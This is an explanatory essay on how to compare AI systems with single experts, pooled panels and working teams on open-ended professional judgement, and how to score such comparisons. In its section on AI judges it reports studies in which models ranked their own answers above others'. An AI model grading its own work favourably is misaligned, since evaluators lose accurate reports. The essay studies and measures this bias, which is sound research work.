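# AI systems against expert human teams on open-ended professional judgement: what the comparisons show and how to design them

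## One expert, a panel or a working team: what is being compared

Open-ended professional judgement means reaching a conclusion or recommendation when several answers are defensible and no answer key exists at the time. Doctors have to decide whether a frail 84-year-old with bowel cancer should have surgery. A lawyer has to advise a client whether to take a settlement offer or go to trial. A manufacturer's managers have to decide whether to enter a foreign market and what to pay for the local competitor they would buy to do so. Competent people disagree about cases like these, and later events only partly show who was right. A patient who dies after surgery might have died without it, and if a client settles, nobody learns how the trial would have ended.

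Psychologists who study groups call such problems judgemental tasks, as distinct from intellective tasks, where an accepted system of logic leads to one correct answer. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, considered only judgemental tasks and defined the best option as the one that most of the information available to the group supports, though it may still turn out to be wrong.

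Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now produce judgements of this kind, and researchers have begun to compare these with professionals' own. They usually test an AI system, meaning a language model together with its instructions, tools and any other models it works with. They compare it with a human baseline, which is human performance under stated conditions. What such a study can show depends heavily on whether that baseline is one person, several people whose separate answers the researchers combine, or a team that works together.

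### The older contest between formulas and experts

Researchers compared statistical rules with expert judgement long before language models existed. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison back to 1928, when the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 paroled prisoners by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each prisoner, Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

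By 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, about 20 studies had compared clinicians with a statistical formula, and the formula had matched or beaten the clinicians in essentially all of them. Forty years later, Grove and Meehl had 136 studies. The formula did better in 64, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. In most of these studies, the clinicians had seen everything the formula used and more. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues put the formula's average advantage at about 10%.

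This record applies only partly to language models. Researchers scored predictions against an outcome or diagnosis they could establish, and each formula answered one fixed question from a fixed list of inputs. A language model can read a whole file and write a recommendation, which is closer to the professional's job and much harder to score.

The older work also contains little evidence about groups. Grove and Meehl's "clinical method" covers both lone clinicians and case conferences, and their tally counts the two together. One early study that did test a group was Wittman's in 1941, which compared a 30-item scale with the prognoses that a hospital's psychiatric staff made at a diagnostic conference. The patients had schizophrenia and were about to have electroshock treatment. The scale was right for 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission, and the staff for 52%. For the 139 who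 did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. The staff did this badly even though a staff meeting also judged how the patients had fared, which probably made their forecasts look more accurate.

### Three claims that share a headline

"AI outperforms experts" can mean that an AI system does better than a typical single expert, a pooled panel or a working team. In a pooled panel, several experts judge separately and a rule such as the median or a majority vote combines their answers. In a working team, several people talk, divide the work and produce one joint answer, with their normal tools and time. Evidence that a system beats the typical expert does not show that it beats a panel or a team. Evidence that it beats a pooled panel does not show that it beats a working team, because a team can do better or worse than a pool of its own members.

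Popular accounts rarely distinguish between one expert, a panel and a working team. According to an article from Cambridge Judge Business School, AI makes better decisions than humans when the decisions are data-driven, but not when they need intuition, ethical judgement or foresight. The human side of the comparison varies across the article's evidence, which includes a business simulation with human executives, an experiment in which human-only teams outlasted human–AI teams, and a creativity test in which one model matched eight to ten people.

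The mismatch can also put the AI system at a disadvantage. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced new results on how well language models predict world events, a reader objected that it had compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters (people selected for outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). That median is the pooled forecast of a panel. The objection is a good one, and simple arithmetic shows how much difference pooling can make.

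### What a majority vote adds

Suppose several experts each predict whether a borrower will default. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of a three-person panel is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total of 78.4%. With five experts, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. An AI system that is right 80% of the time therefore beats a single expert by ten points and narrowly beats the panel of three, but loses to the panel of five.

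The Marquis de Condorcet published this reasoning in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the modern statement: if every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance exceeds one half, and the voters' successes are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. The theorem applies only to decisions that can be correct or incorrect by some external standard. This limits its use for much open-ended judgement, where it may be unclear whether such a standard exists.

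Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Even experts who never speak to each other read the same file, trained in the same methods and work under the same conditions. If the file contains a mislabelled scan, five radiologists working separately will tend to make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a resulting dilemma. One can restore independence by looking only at cases that share the same evidence and circumstances, but some of those cases will mislead most experts, and on those a larger majority is *more* likely to be wrong.

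The effect can be large. Suppose the average expert is still right 70% of the time, but three quarters of cases are fairly easy, with each expert right on 80% of them, and a quarter are misleading, with each expert right on 40%. A majority of five is then right on 94.2% of the easy cases but only 31.7% of the misleading ones, or 78.6% overall, so the AI system at 80% now beats the panel. Adding experts raises the panel's accuracy to a little over 80% at about eleven members. Accuracy then slowly declines towards 75%, because a very large panel gets nearly every easy case right and nearly every misleading case wrong. Researchers therefore have to measure a panel's accuracy directly, because they can't work it out from the accuracy of the individual experts alone.

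### What an average adds

For numerical estimates (a company's value, the damages a court will award, the months a patient has left), the usual rule is to take the mean or the median, so that overestimates and underestimates offset each other. In Francis Galton's classic example, a weight-guessing contest at a country fair, the median guess of nearly 800 people was nine pounds above the ox's true weight. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), a review of later research, reports that simple rules like these do at least as well as more elaborate ones, and that the mean of a panel's forecasts is more accurate than its average member except in rare circumstances.

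How much cancels depends on how far the experts share their errors. Let each expert's estimates scatter around the truth with standard deviation s, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two experts. The sum of n estimates has a variance made up of n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With s = 10, r = 0.3 and n = 5, the formula gives a variance of 44, so the spread of the panel's average is 6.6, compared with 10 for a single expert. For five fully independent experts, it would be 4.5. As n grows, the variance approaches rs², so adding experts can never bring the spread below 5.5, because they all share the remaining error.

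An AI system whose estimates typically miss by 7 would beat a single one of these experts and narrowly beat the average of three, which has a spread of 7.3, but it would lose to the average of five. A system that typically misses by 5 would beat any panel of such experts. The table gives both calculations and adds r = 0 and r = 0.6 for comparison.

| Number of experts | Majority right, all cases equally hard | Majority right, a quarter of cases misleading | Spread of average, r = 0 | Spread, r = 0.3 | Spread, r = 0.6 |
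|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% | 5.8 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.6% | 4.5 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.2% | 3.3 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| Very many | 100% | 75.0% | 0 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) makes the same point by equating a set of dependent experts with a smaller number of independent experts who carry as much information. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu) writes that smaller number as n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of dependent experts and r is the correlation between them. At r = 0.3, five experts carry as much information as about 2.3 independent ones, and adding more experts cannot raise that figure above about 3.3.

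Real correlations look higher than 0.3. Broomell and Budescu describe 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and whose forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. They also cite figures of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Using 0.76 in the formula would make five doctors equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. That is probably too low, because the formula depends on the correlation between experts' errors. The correlation between their opinions can overstate this, since good experts agree partly because they are tracking the same truth. Even so, five specialists from one department may be a much weaker opponent than "five experts" suggests. Broomell and Budescu cite 1978 work by Hogarth showing that a new panel member helps more by lowering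 the panel's average correlation than by having the best individual record.

Averaging does not remove a bias that the whole panel shares. If every valuer in a city overprices flats by 8%, the average valuation is also 8% too high, and a bigger panel only makes that average look more certain.

### How working teams lose ground

Most important professional judgements come from people who confer, so a panel whose separate judgements are pooled is partly a researcher's construction. In principle, a team should do better than such a panel, because its members can correct each other's mistakes and combine what they know. The psychologist Ivan Steiner argued in 1972 that groups seldom produce as much as their members could achieve together, a shortfall known as process loss. *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* gives his equation as actual productivity equals potential productivity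 minus process loss.

Measuring the gap requires an estimate of the group's potential. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) explains that psychologists get one by having the same people, or similar ones, work separately and then combining their results in the way the task allows. In the chapter's invented example, one person pulls a weight of 100 kg and a group of four pulls 105 kg. The group has beaten the individual but fallen far short of its potential. Similarly, when an AI system beats a team, the team may have been hardly better than one of its members.

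How members' performance combines into a group's potential depends on the kind of task. When contributions add up, as in listing ideas, the group's potential is their sum. When every member must succeed, as with climbers on one rope, it is the weakest member's performance. When the group chooses one proposal out of several, as most panels of professionals do, it is the best member's performance. If three independent experts are each right 70% of the time, at least one of them is right 97.3% of the time, while a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time.

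A team would gain that whole difference if everyone accepted the right answer as soon as someone proposed it. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck call this a eureka effect. It is common in puzzles but rare in open-ended judgement, so the team has to choose between proposals on other grounds.

Rank is one of those grounds. In 1954 Torrance gave a problem to three-person American air force crews, each with a pilot, a navigator and a gunner, in descending order of status. Crews failed to adopt the correct solution in a tenth of cases when the pilot had found it before the discussion, and in a third of cases when the gunner had. The number of supporters is another ground, as groups often prefer a wrong answer held by most members to a right answer held by a minority. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck also describe more ordinary losses. People put in less effort when nobody can identify their contribution or when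 they suspect that others are coasting. In brainstorming sessions only one person can speak at a time, and a group that meets hardly ever produces as many ideas as the same number of people writing lists alone.

### Information that nobody mentions

Stasser and Titus identified a subtler loss. Suppose three people must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing, so a fully informed person would choose A. All three people know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. The other six facts for A are split among them, two each. Each person therefore knows three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B.

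Pooling the panel's answers can't solve this problem. B wins a vote three to nil, and averaging does no better, because both methods combine the members' conclusions, which don't reflect the missing facts. The members can bring those facts together only by talking, but they are more likely to mention facts that they share. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of bringing it up, a fact that all four members of a group know has a 76% chance of being mentioned (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact that only one member knows has a 30% chance. People also tend to recall and argue for points that support the option they already prefer.

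In their experiment, groups of four university students chose between three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A's full profile had eight positive items, four neutral and four negative, while B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative. In some groups, every student read the full profiles, and 83% of those groups chose A, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. In others, each student read only two of A's eight positive items, though the group together had all eight. Those groups tended to choose whichever candidate most members had favoured before the discussion. Tests of what the students remembered before and after the discussion indicated that it had maintained their one-sided impressions of the candidates.

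Students choosing between fictional candidates differ from a hospital tumour board, whose members have met before and know which of them read the pathology slides. Two further experiments help to judge how much this difference matters. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups again focused on what everyone knew, yet the quality of their decisions depended only on how much *unshared* information came up. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a criminal case to solve. Groups of strangers were best at naming the culprit when every member had the same evidence, but groups containing people who already knew each other did best when each member held clues that the others lacked. The strangers had mostly aggregated their opinions,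 whereas the acquaintances had exchanged information.

In a comparison with AI, a researcher who recruits five consultants, introduces them over video and gives them an hour is testing a group of strangers. If the relevant knowledge is split between specialties, that group will probably do worse than a team that has worked together for years. If everyone on both sides gets the same written summary, the experiment removes the main reason for having a team, which is to pool information that its members hold separately.

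### Structured procedures such as Delphi

Some methods are meant to let experts exchange information while limiting the damage from rank and conformity. The best known is Delphi. As Rowe and Wright (2001) describe it, a coordinator controls what information passes between anonymous panellists over several rounds of estimates, and the average of the final round serves as the group's judgement. They recommend between five and 20 experts.

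To estimate a court award this way, eight lawyers each write down a figure without seeing anyone else's. The coordinator circulates the figures, ideally with the reasons behind them, and each lawyer privately revises or keeps their own. After another round or two, the coordinator averages the final figures. The figures are anonymous, so nobody can discount the junior associate's because of rank. The method doesn't require consensus, so a lawyer who still disagrees at the end doesn't have to give in. The feedback is the weak point, because if only the numbers circulate, a fact known to just one panellist stays hidden, as it would in a vote.

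In a looser alternative, estimate–talk–estimate, experts give a figure, discuss the question openly and then give a new figure in private. *When oracles fail* describes an experiment that compared this method with Delphi and two other procedures on probability forecasts, and concludes that combining a group's opinions can be substantially better than relying on a single expert. Delphi and estimate–talk–estimate both fall between a pooled panel and a working team, because the experts influence each other but a formula combines their final figures.

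### Where a team can beat the pool

Despite these losses, a team that confers can do better than a vote when its members differ in skill. Suppose a panel consists of one specialist who is right 90% of the time and two generalists who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right only 79.2% of the time, because the two generalists can outvote the specialist. A team that recognises the specialist and defers to them is right 90% of the time. If the team defers to rank instead, whether this helps depends on how closely rank matches expertise.

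A team can also split the job. Valuing an acquisition requires judging the target's tax position, its pending lawsuits and the state of its factories, and one person can seldom judge all three well. In a pooled panel, each member would judge most of the parts poorly, and the pooling rule would combine those poor judgements. A working team gives each part to the person who can do it. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that beating pooled individuals is good evidence that an AI system would beat a team on complex work, and it grows stronger as the task gets longer and more varied.

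Discussion can help even on simple questions where nobody has special knowledge. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, summarise experiments in which people first estimated quantities alone and then talked in small groups until they agreed. The average of a few of these group answers was more accurate than the average of a large crowd's independent answers. They note that the evidence is mixed, since other experiments found that social influence made people herd and become less accurate. Seeing only someone else's number may well help less than hearing the reasoning behind it.

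### The AI side has the same choice

Researchers can also test an AI system in several forms. The simplest is a single run, in which the model gets the case once and its first answer counts. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, researchers can instead ask the same question many times and take the median or majority answer. They can also have several agents, either copies of one model or different models, read each other's reasoning and debate to reach a joint answer.

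The formula for averages applies to repeated runs of a model as it does to people. Pooling many runs of one model removes the random scatter between them but does not remove errors that come from the model's training, because every run shares them.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues compared pooling with discussion, using three small, cheap models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first answered alone. The models then talked in groups of three, in messages averaging seven words, until they agreed or had completed ten rounds. One task, rating 100 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, comes close to open-ended professional judgement. Human reviewers had accepted half of the papers for oral presentation and rejected the other half. On this task, as well as counting disks in a jar, spotting sabotage by an AI agent and forecasting World Cup football, the agreed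 answers were more accurate than the average of the same models' separate answers. In the jar task, the mean squared error (on a logarithmic scale) fell from 0.195 to 0.164. The paper result needs some caution because the ratings were scored against the reviewers' decisions, which may themselves be wrong about a paper's quality.

When the three debaters were copies of one model, however, debate did not reliably improve on the plain average of their separate answers, either for the jar or for the subset of papers the researchers checked. The theory of panels predicts roughly this result, because copies share most of what they know and most of their mistakes, and so have little to tell each other. The study did not test the largest models, so we don't know whether the result holds for them. We also don't know whether it holds when copies search for different evidence or take on different parts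 of a job, since each would then have information the others lack.

Creativity works differently, because a group's ideas can be pooled. In the test mentioned in the Cambridge Judge Business School article, ten answers from one model were collectively as creative as eight to ten people, and every two answers after that added as much as one more person. This result concerns the variety of ideas, so it doesn't show whether ten runs of a model choose as wisely as a committee of ten.

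In three of the four tasks, one model on its own beat the mixed group, a complication also familiar from human panels. Google's model did so on the jar and football tasks and Anthropic's on the papers task, but Google's was the weakest of the three at spotting sabotage. Nobody could have named the winner beforehand. A researcher who tries several models and several ways of combining them, then compares the best result with a panel of doctors, therefore gives the AI side an advantage the doctors did not get, unless someone also picks the best doctor after seeing the scores.

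## How judgement without an answer key is scored

Comparing an AI system with a doctor, a panel or a team means marking both sides' answers, but open-ended questions have no answer key. Researchers use four substitutes: they wait to see what happens, ask experts to compare two pieces of work without knowing who produced which (a blind comparison), mark each piece against a list of criteria written in advance (a rubric), or have a language model do the marking in place of a human expert (an AI judge). With any of the four, the side that scores higher may not have done the better work.

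### Waiting for the outcome

Outcomes are the most trustworthy way to score judgement, because good prose can't change what happens to a patient or a company. When the judgement is a probability that something will happen by a given date, researchers can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Most professional advice is harder to score, partly because only the option someone chose has an outcome, and partly because luck affects that outcome. A tumour board that rightly recommends an operation with a 95% survival rate will still lose one patient in twenty on average. If one board's patients survive 80% of the time and another's 75%, a study needs about 1,100 patients per board to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few panels of consultants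 could discuss that many cases for a research project.

Some researchers use a proxy to shorten the wait. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, describe a program that proposes new combinations of ideas for research on language models. Using only papers from before 2025, they ranked 1.14 million three-idea combinations and checked the top 10,000 against the 2,424 that appeared in papers in 2025. The top 10,000 included 762 of those, compared with about 21 expected from a random ranking. This does test the program against later events, but only against what researchers went on to publish, so a good idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss. That is a drawback when the program is meant to find ideas that researchers tend to overlook.

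### Blind comparison, and how far graders agree

In a blind comparison, an expert grader reads the original request and two unlabelled pieces of work, then picks the better one. The AI system's win rate is the share of comparisons its work wins, with ties counted by the study's stated rule. This method needs no answer key, and graders can reward a good approach that nobody anticipated.

Expert grading has a weakness, which is that experts disagree. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems on German law, describes an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exam answers from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by 6.47 points on average, and only 42% of marks were within one point of the answer's mean. The pass mark is 4, so a gap that large can separate a fail from a comfortable pass.

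The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two graders give the same verdict. It flatters them when one verdict is common. If two law-firm partners each approve 90% of the memos they see, they will agree on 82% of memos even if they approve at random (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Partners who agree on 85% of memos have a kappa of only 0.17. Two graders who agree on 71% of blind comparisons, and who each choose either side half the time, have a much higher kappa of 0.42 because they would agree by chance only 50% of the time.

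Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It works with any number of graders, with missing marks, and with ordered scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. Researchers differ on how high it needs to be. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) aim for 0.67 because they write standards that any two experts should be able to apply the same way. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) accept 0.2 as a sign that graders share some signal, even on a subjective task.

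A large clinical study shows how much the choice of agreement measure matters. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, June 2026), 149 American physicians compared four AI systems' answers to questions that doctors had actually asked. The systems were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool whose maker ran the survey. The physicians agreed with each other 74% to 77% of the time, but Feng and colleagues counted two physicians as agreeing if their answers were within one step on a five-point scale. People choosing all five points equally often at random would agree 52% of the time by that standard. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises wide disagreements more heavily, was 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the five qualities the physicians rated and 0.09 on the fifth,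 how easy an answer is to verify. Feng and colleagues call agreement on the first four "moderate to high", but by the usual conventions it is only fair.

### What noisy graders do to a win rate

In a test by OpenAI that compared AI systems' work with that of professionals, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, report that expert graders agreed 71% of the time. That is enough to estimate how far noise distorts a win rate. Let each grader pick the better piece with probability *a*, and let the graders err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

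a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71

The solution implies that each grader picks the better work about 82% of the time. If the AI system's work is truly better in 70% of comparisons, a grader will report an AI win in about 63% of them. That total includes comparisons where the AI system's work is better and the grader picks it (0.70 × 0.82), and those where the human's work is better but the grader wrongly picks the AI system's (0.30 × 0.18). The majority of three graders picks the better work 92% of the time and reports a win rate of about 67%.

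| Two graders agree | Each picks the better work | True 70% win rate appears as (one grader) | (majority of three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 70% | 58% | 61% |
| 71% | 82% | 63% | 67% |
| 80% | 89% | 65% | 69% |
| 90% | 95% | 68% | 70% |

This kind of noise pulls every win rate towards 50%, so it makes both leads and deficits look smaller than they are. In a large enough sample, it doesn't change which side wins.

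The calculation assumes that one piece really is better, that the graders are equally skilled, that all comparisons are equally hard, that graders are as likely to err towards the AI system as towards the human, and that their errors are independent. Unequal skill makes little difference. If one grader is right 95% of the time and the other 73%, they agree about 71% of the time, and their average accuracy is 84%. Uneven difficulty matters more for interpretation, because if most disagreement comes from pairs that are nearly equal in quality, the graders are more than 82% accurate on the pairs where the choice has consequences.

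A bias that the graders share does far more damage. Suppose the AI system's work is better in half of the comparisons. In another fifth it is worse, but it is longer and smoother, and each grader prefers it with the same 82% probability. The graders still agree 71% of the time, a single grader reports a win rate of 63%, and the majority of three reports 67%, exactly as they would for a system with a true win rate of 70%. Adding graders moves the result towards 70% and away from the true 50%. The graders' verdicts can't reveal this problem, so someone has to check the work in another way.

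### Marking against a rubric

A rubric breaks the overall verdict into parts. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that rubrics are appealing because their criteria can be specific to each task and the grader makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, instead of weighing two long documents against each other or deciding what seven out of ten means.

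Rubrics suit professions that reason in a fixed form. German law students learn to name the legal rule, define its elements, apply each element to the facts and conclude. Nagl and colleagues built a 100-point rubric around those steps, and padding an answer does not seem to raise its score. Some solutions, mostly by the strongest models, ran to more than 2,000 words but got at most half marks for applying the law to the facts and for depth.

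A written standard can also help experts agree. Goldfarb and colleagues gave pairs of experts a set of rules, which the experts had not written, for judging AI answers about the news. On new material, alpha was 0.83 for classifying the type of source cited, 0.72 for whether an answer was politically neutral and 0.65 for the direction in which a biased answer leaned. Agreement was lower on questions that needed more interpretation. It is easier to agree on the type of a source than on whether advice is good, so a rubric can achieve high agreement by asking only questions that need little interpretation.

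The main weakness of a rubric is that its writer decides in advance what a good answer contains. If the list for a market-entry report includes "recommends a price for the local competitor", a consultant who shows that the client should stay out of the market loses marks. Feng and colleagues chose head-to-head comparison partly for this reason, and they cite research that found rubrics substantially less accurate, particularly in fields that need a lot of expertise. In *BenGER*, the AI judge and the human graders tended to disagree when a solution reached its result by a different route from the reference solution.

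Scoring against a list of required points also favours whoever includes everything. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) therefore use two measures together in *EnterpriseVal*, a method for deciding whether a company should rely on an AI system for a given job. They measure the share of an expert's key points that a document covers and the share of its sentences that are irrelevant. In their trial at a global bank, the model with the higher coverage included 99% of the key points in credit memos, but 23% of its sentences were irrelevant. They concede that an expert must first write a reference answer, which is harder for open-ended advice.

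### When the panel's consensus is the answer key

Many studies treat whatever a panel of experts agreed on as correct, so the panel scores 100% by definition. An AI system can equal that score only by agreeing with the panel on every case, and it loses a mark whenever it is right and the panel is wrong. If the panel is right on 85% of yes-or-no cases and an AI system is right on 95%, with independent errors, the system will score 81.5% and appear weaker than the panel despite being right more often.

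Panel members also have an advantage because their own votes help set the key. If five experts are each right 70% of the time, independently, and their majority vote is the key, each member will match it 74.6% of the time. An equally skilled outsider, human or machine, will match it only 63.5% of the time. An AI system would have to be right about 86% of the time to score as well as the members.

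Leaving out one expert at a time removes this advantage. The researcher compares both the omitted expert and the AI system with the consensus of the remaining experts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turned this idea into a formal test of whether a model can replace a human grader. At least three people and the model grade the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets aside one person, say Anna, and checks on each item whether the model's grade or Anna's is closer to the remaining people's grades, crediting both if they tie. The model beats Anna if its share of credited items is higher than hers minus an allowance, and the difference is statistically significant. The researcher repeats this for every person, adjusts for having run several tests, and passes the model if it beats at least half of them. On nine of the paper's ten datasets,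 at least one model passed.

The allowance reflects the higher cost of human graders and makes the test easier to pass. Nagl and colleagues, following the test's recommendations, use 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.20 for experts. With an allowance of 0.20 and enough items, a model could earn credit on 75% of items against Anna's 90% and still count as beating her. A pass therefore means that the model is good enough to replace a person. A researcher who wants to show that the model is better than a person has to set the allowance to zero.

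The original test needs the same people to grade every item, which is often impractical. Omar and colleagues therefore draw a few human grades for each item, replace one with the model's grade, and check whether Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, falls. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than about 10%. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of the model-dataset pairs, or 47% when each model used its best prompt.

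Both tests reward closeness to what the human graders have in common, including their shared mistakes, and both compare the AI system with a typical individual. Neither can show that an AI system is better than the whole panel. That requires a standard the panel didn't set, such as a later outcome, or a second group of experts who compare the first panel's joint answer with the AI system's answer without knowing which is which. The second group may be noisy or biased too, but this design at least allows the AI system to be rated above the panel. It also helps to know how much the answer key depends on who sat on the panel. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether an equally qualified panel would have produced a materially different key.

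### Length, polish and recognisable style

The shared bias most likely to matter in contests between people and language models is a preference for long, fluent, well-formatted text, which models produce easily. When Feng and colleagues split their physicians' ratings by length, each of the four systems won more often than it lost on accuracy and completeness when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5, whose answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, came last on every quality. Ratings of the sources behind an answer depended least on length.

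This doesn't prove that length swayed the physicians, because longer answers may contain more correct and useful information. But the median physician spent about two minutes on each comparison, and someone in a hurry is probably more likely to take length as a sign of quality.

Even when grading is blind, a model's style can reveal its identity. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but noticed that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person and that Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader who recognises a machine's prose can mark it down out of hostility or up out of admiration. Familiarity with a tool may also bias grading. Half of the physicians in the clinical study had OpenEvidence accounts, and the tool still led among those who did not, but by a smaller margin.

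One remedy is to put all entries into the same form. Feng and colleagues displayed every answer in identical formatting and hid the citations in their main analysis, since citation habits can reveal which system wrote an answer. Artiles and colleagues had one model write up every research idea from the same instructions, whichever method had selected it, so that graders would judge the ideas. This works well for a short idea. With a 20-page legal opinion, the rewriting model may correct an error in the human's draft or drop a qualification that the argument needs, so someone has to check the new version against the original. Rewriting also removes differences in clarity, which is part of what clients pay for. A study can report one result for the work as delivered and another for its substance.

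The other remedy is to check claims one by one. Ali and colleagues split a document into sentences and count those that assert something the permitted sources do not support. They also check whether each paragraph uses the passages it cites. Fluent writing has no advantage because the checker applies the same narrow test to every sentence. The method needs care because one sentence can contain several claims. It also can't establish whether the advice is wise. For example, a memo recommending an acquisition could pass every check but omit a lawsuit that makes the purchase a mistake.

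### How reliable AI judges are

AI judges are popular because expert time is expensive. They work well when they have an answer key, but open-ended judgement tasks lack one. In *DeepSpecs* (2025), which deals with technical questions about 5G networks, the AI judge saw the correct answer alongside the two candidate answers and agreed with domain experts on 92.4% of 144 pairs.

Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs of clinical answers as the physicians. The models generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but not on the order of the rest. Rank correlations with the physicians (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one) averaged −0.200 for GPT-5.5, 0.467 for Gemini and 0.267 for Claude. If there were no ties, these averages would mean that GPT-5.5 placed two systems in the same order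 as the physicians 40% of the time, Gemini 73% and Claude 63%. GPT-5.5's low score was largely due to it rating its own answers highly, especially for accuracy and clinical usefulness. Combining the three judges into a jury gave a correlation of −0.067. With only four systems to rank, each correlation is based on six pairs of systems, so the exact figures could easily change.

The AI judges' winning margins were also wider than the physicians', which Feng and colleagues call overconfidence. Some of the difference may come from disagreement among the physicians, which pulls their margins towards zero. A judge that applies the same preference every time has no such disagreement to narrow its margins, whether or not the preference is sound.

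A later study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), isolated self-preference more cleanly. Eight models answered the same 620 clinical questions, and each then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to every question. The study compared the rank each answer received from its own model with the average rank from the other seven. Because both ranks are for the same answer, its quality cancels out. All eight models ranked their own answers higher, by 1.22 positions on average. A rubric did not remove the effect, and showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced it by only 0.09 positions.

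When an AI system competes with people, it and closely related models must therefore be excluded as judges, but that may not be enough. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues suggesting that AI judges may prefer AI-written clinical answers to human ones, mainly because of their length and wording. In one of those experiments, long answers still scored highly when attached to unrelated questions. AI judges also tend to favour answers in a particular position, according to earlier research reviewed in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Researchers can deal with that by running each comparison in both orders. But neither this nor adding more judges removes a bias that all the judges share, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out about the standard defences.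 In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested five judges on feedback for dental hygiene students and also concluded that agreement between judges can't show that they are accurate, and that only independent expert grading can.

The most favourable evidence comes from Artiles and colleagues, who asked 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise to compare pairs of AI-written research reports. Five people judged each of the ten pairs. The AI judge, GPT-5.5, matched individual experts 68% of the time, while experts matched each other 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 also matched the expert majority on eight of the ten pairs.

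Under the noisy-grader formula, experts who agree 58% of the time would each be right about 70% of the time, so a perfect judge would match them only 70% of the time. A judge that matches them 68% of the time would be right on about 95% of pairs. But the 95% confidence interval on that 68% runs from 54% to 80%. The lower end corresponds to a judge that is right just 60% of the time, and the upper end is above the 70% that a perfect judge would reach. Ten pairs are therefore too few to tell a weak judge from a perfect one. The judge may also have matched the experts by sharing their taste for a certain kind of report.

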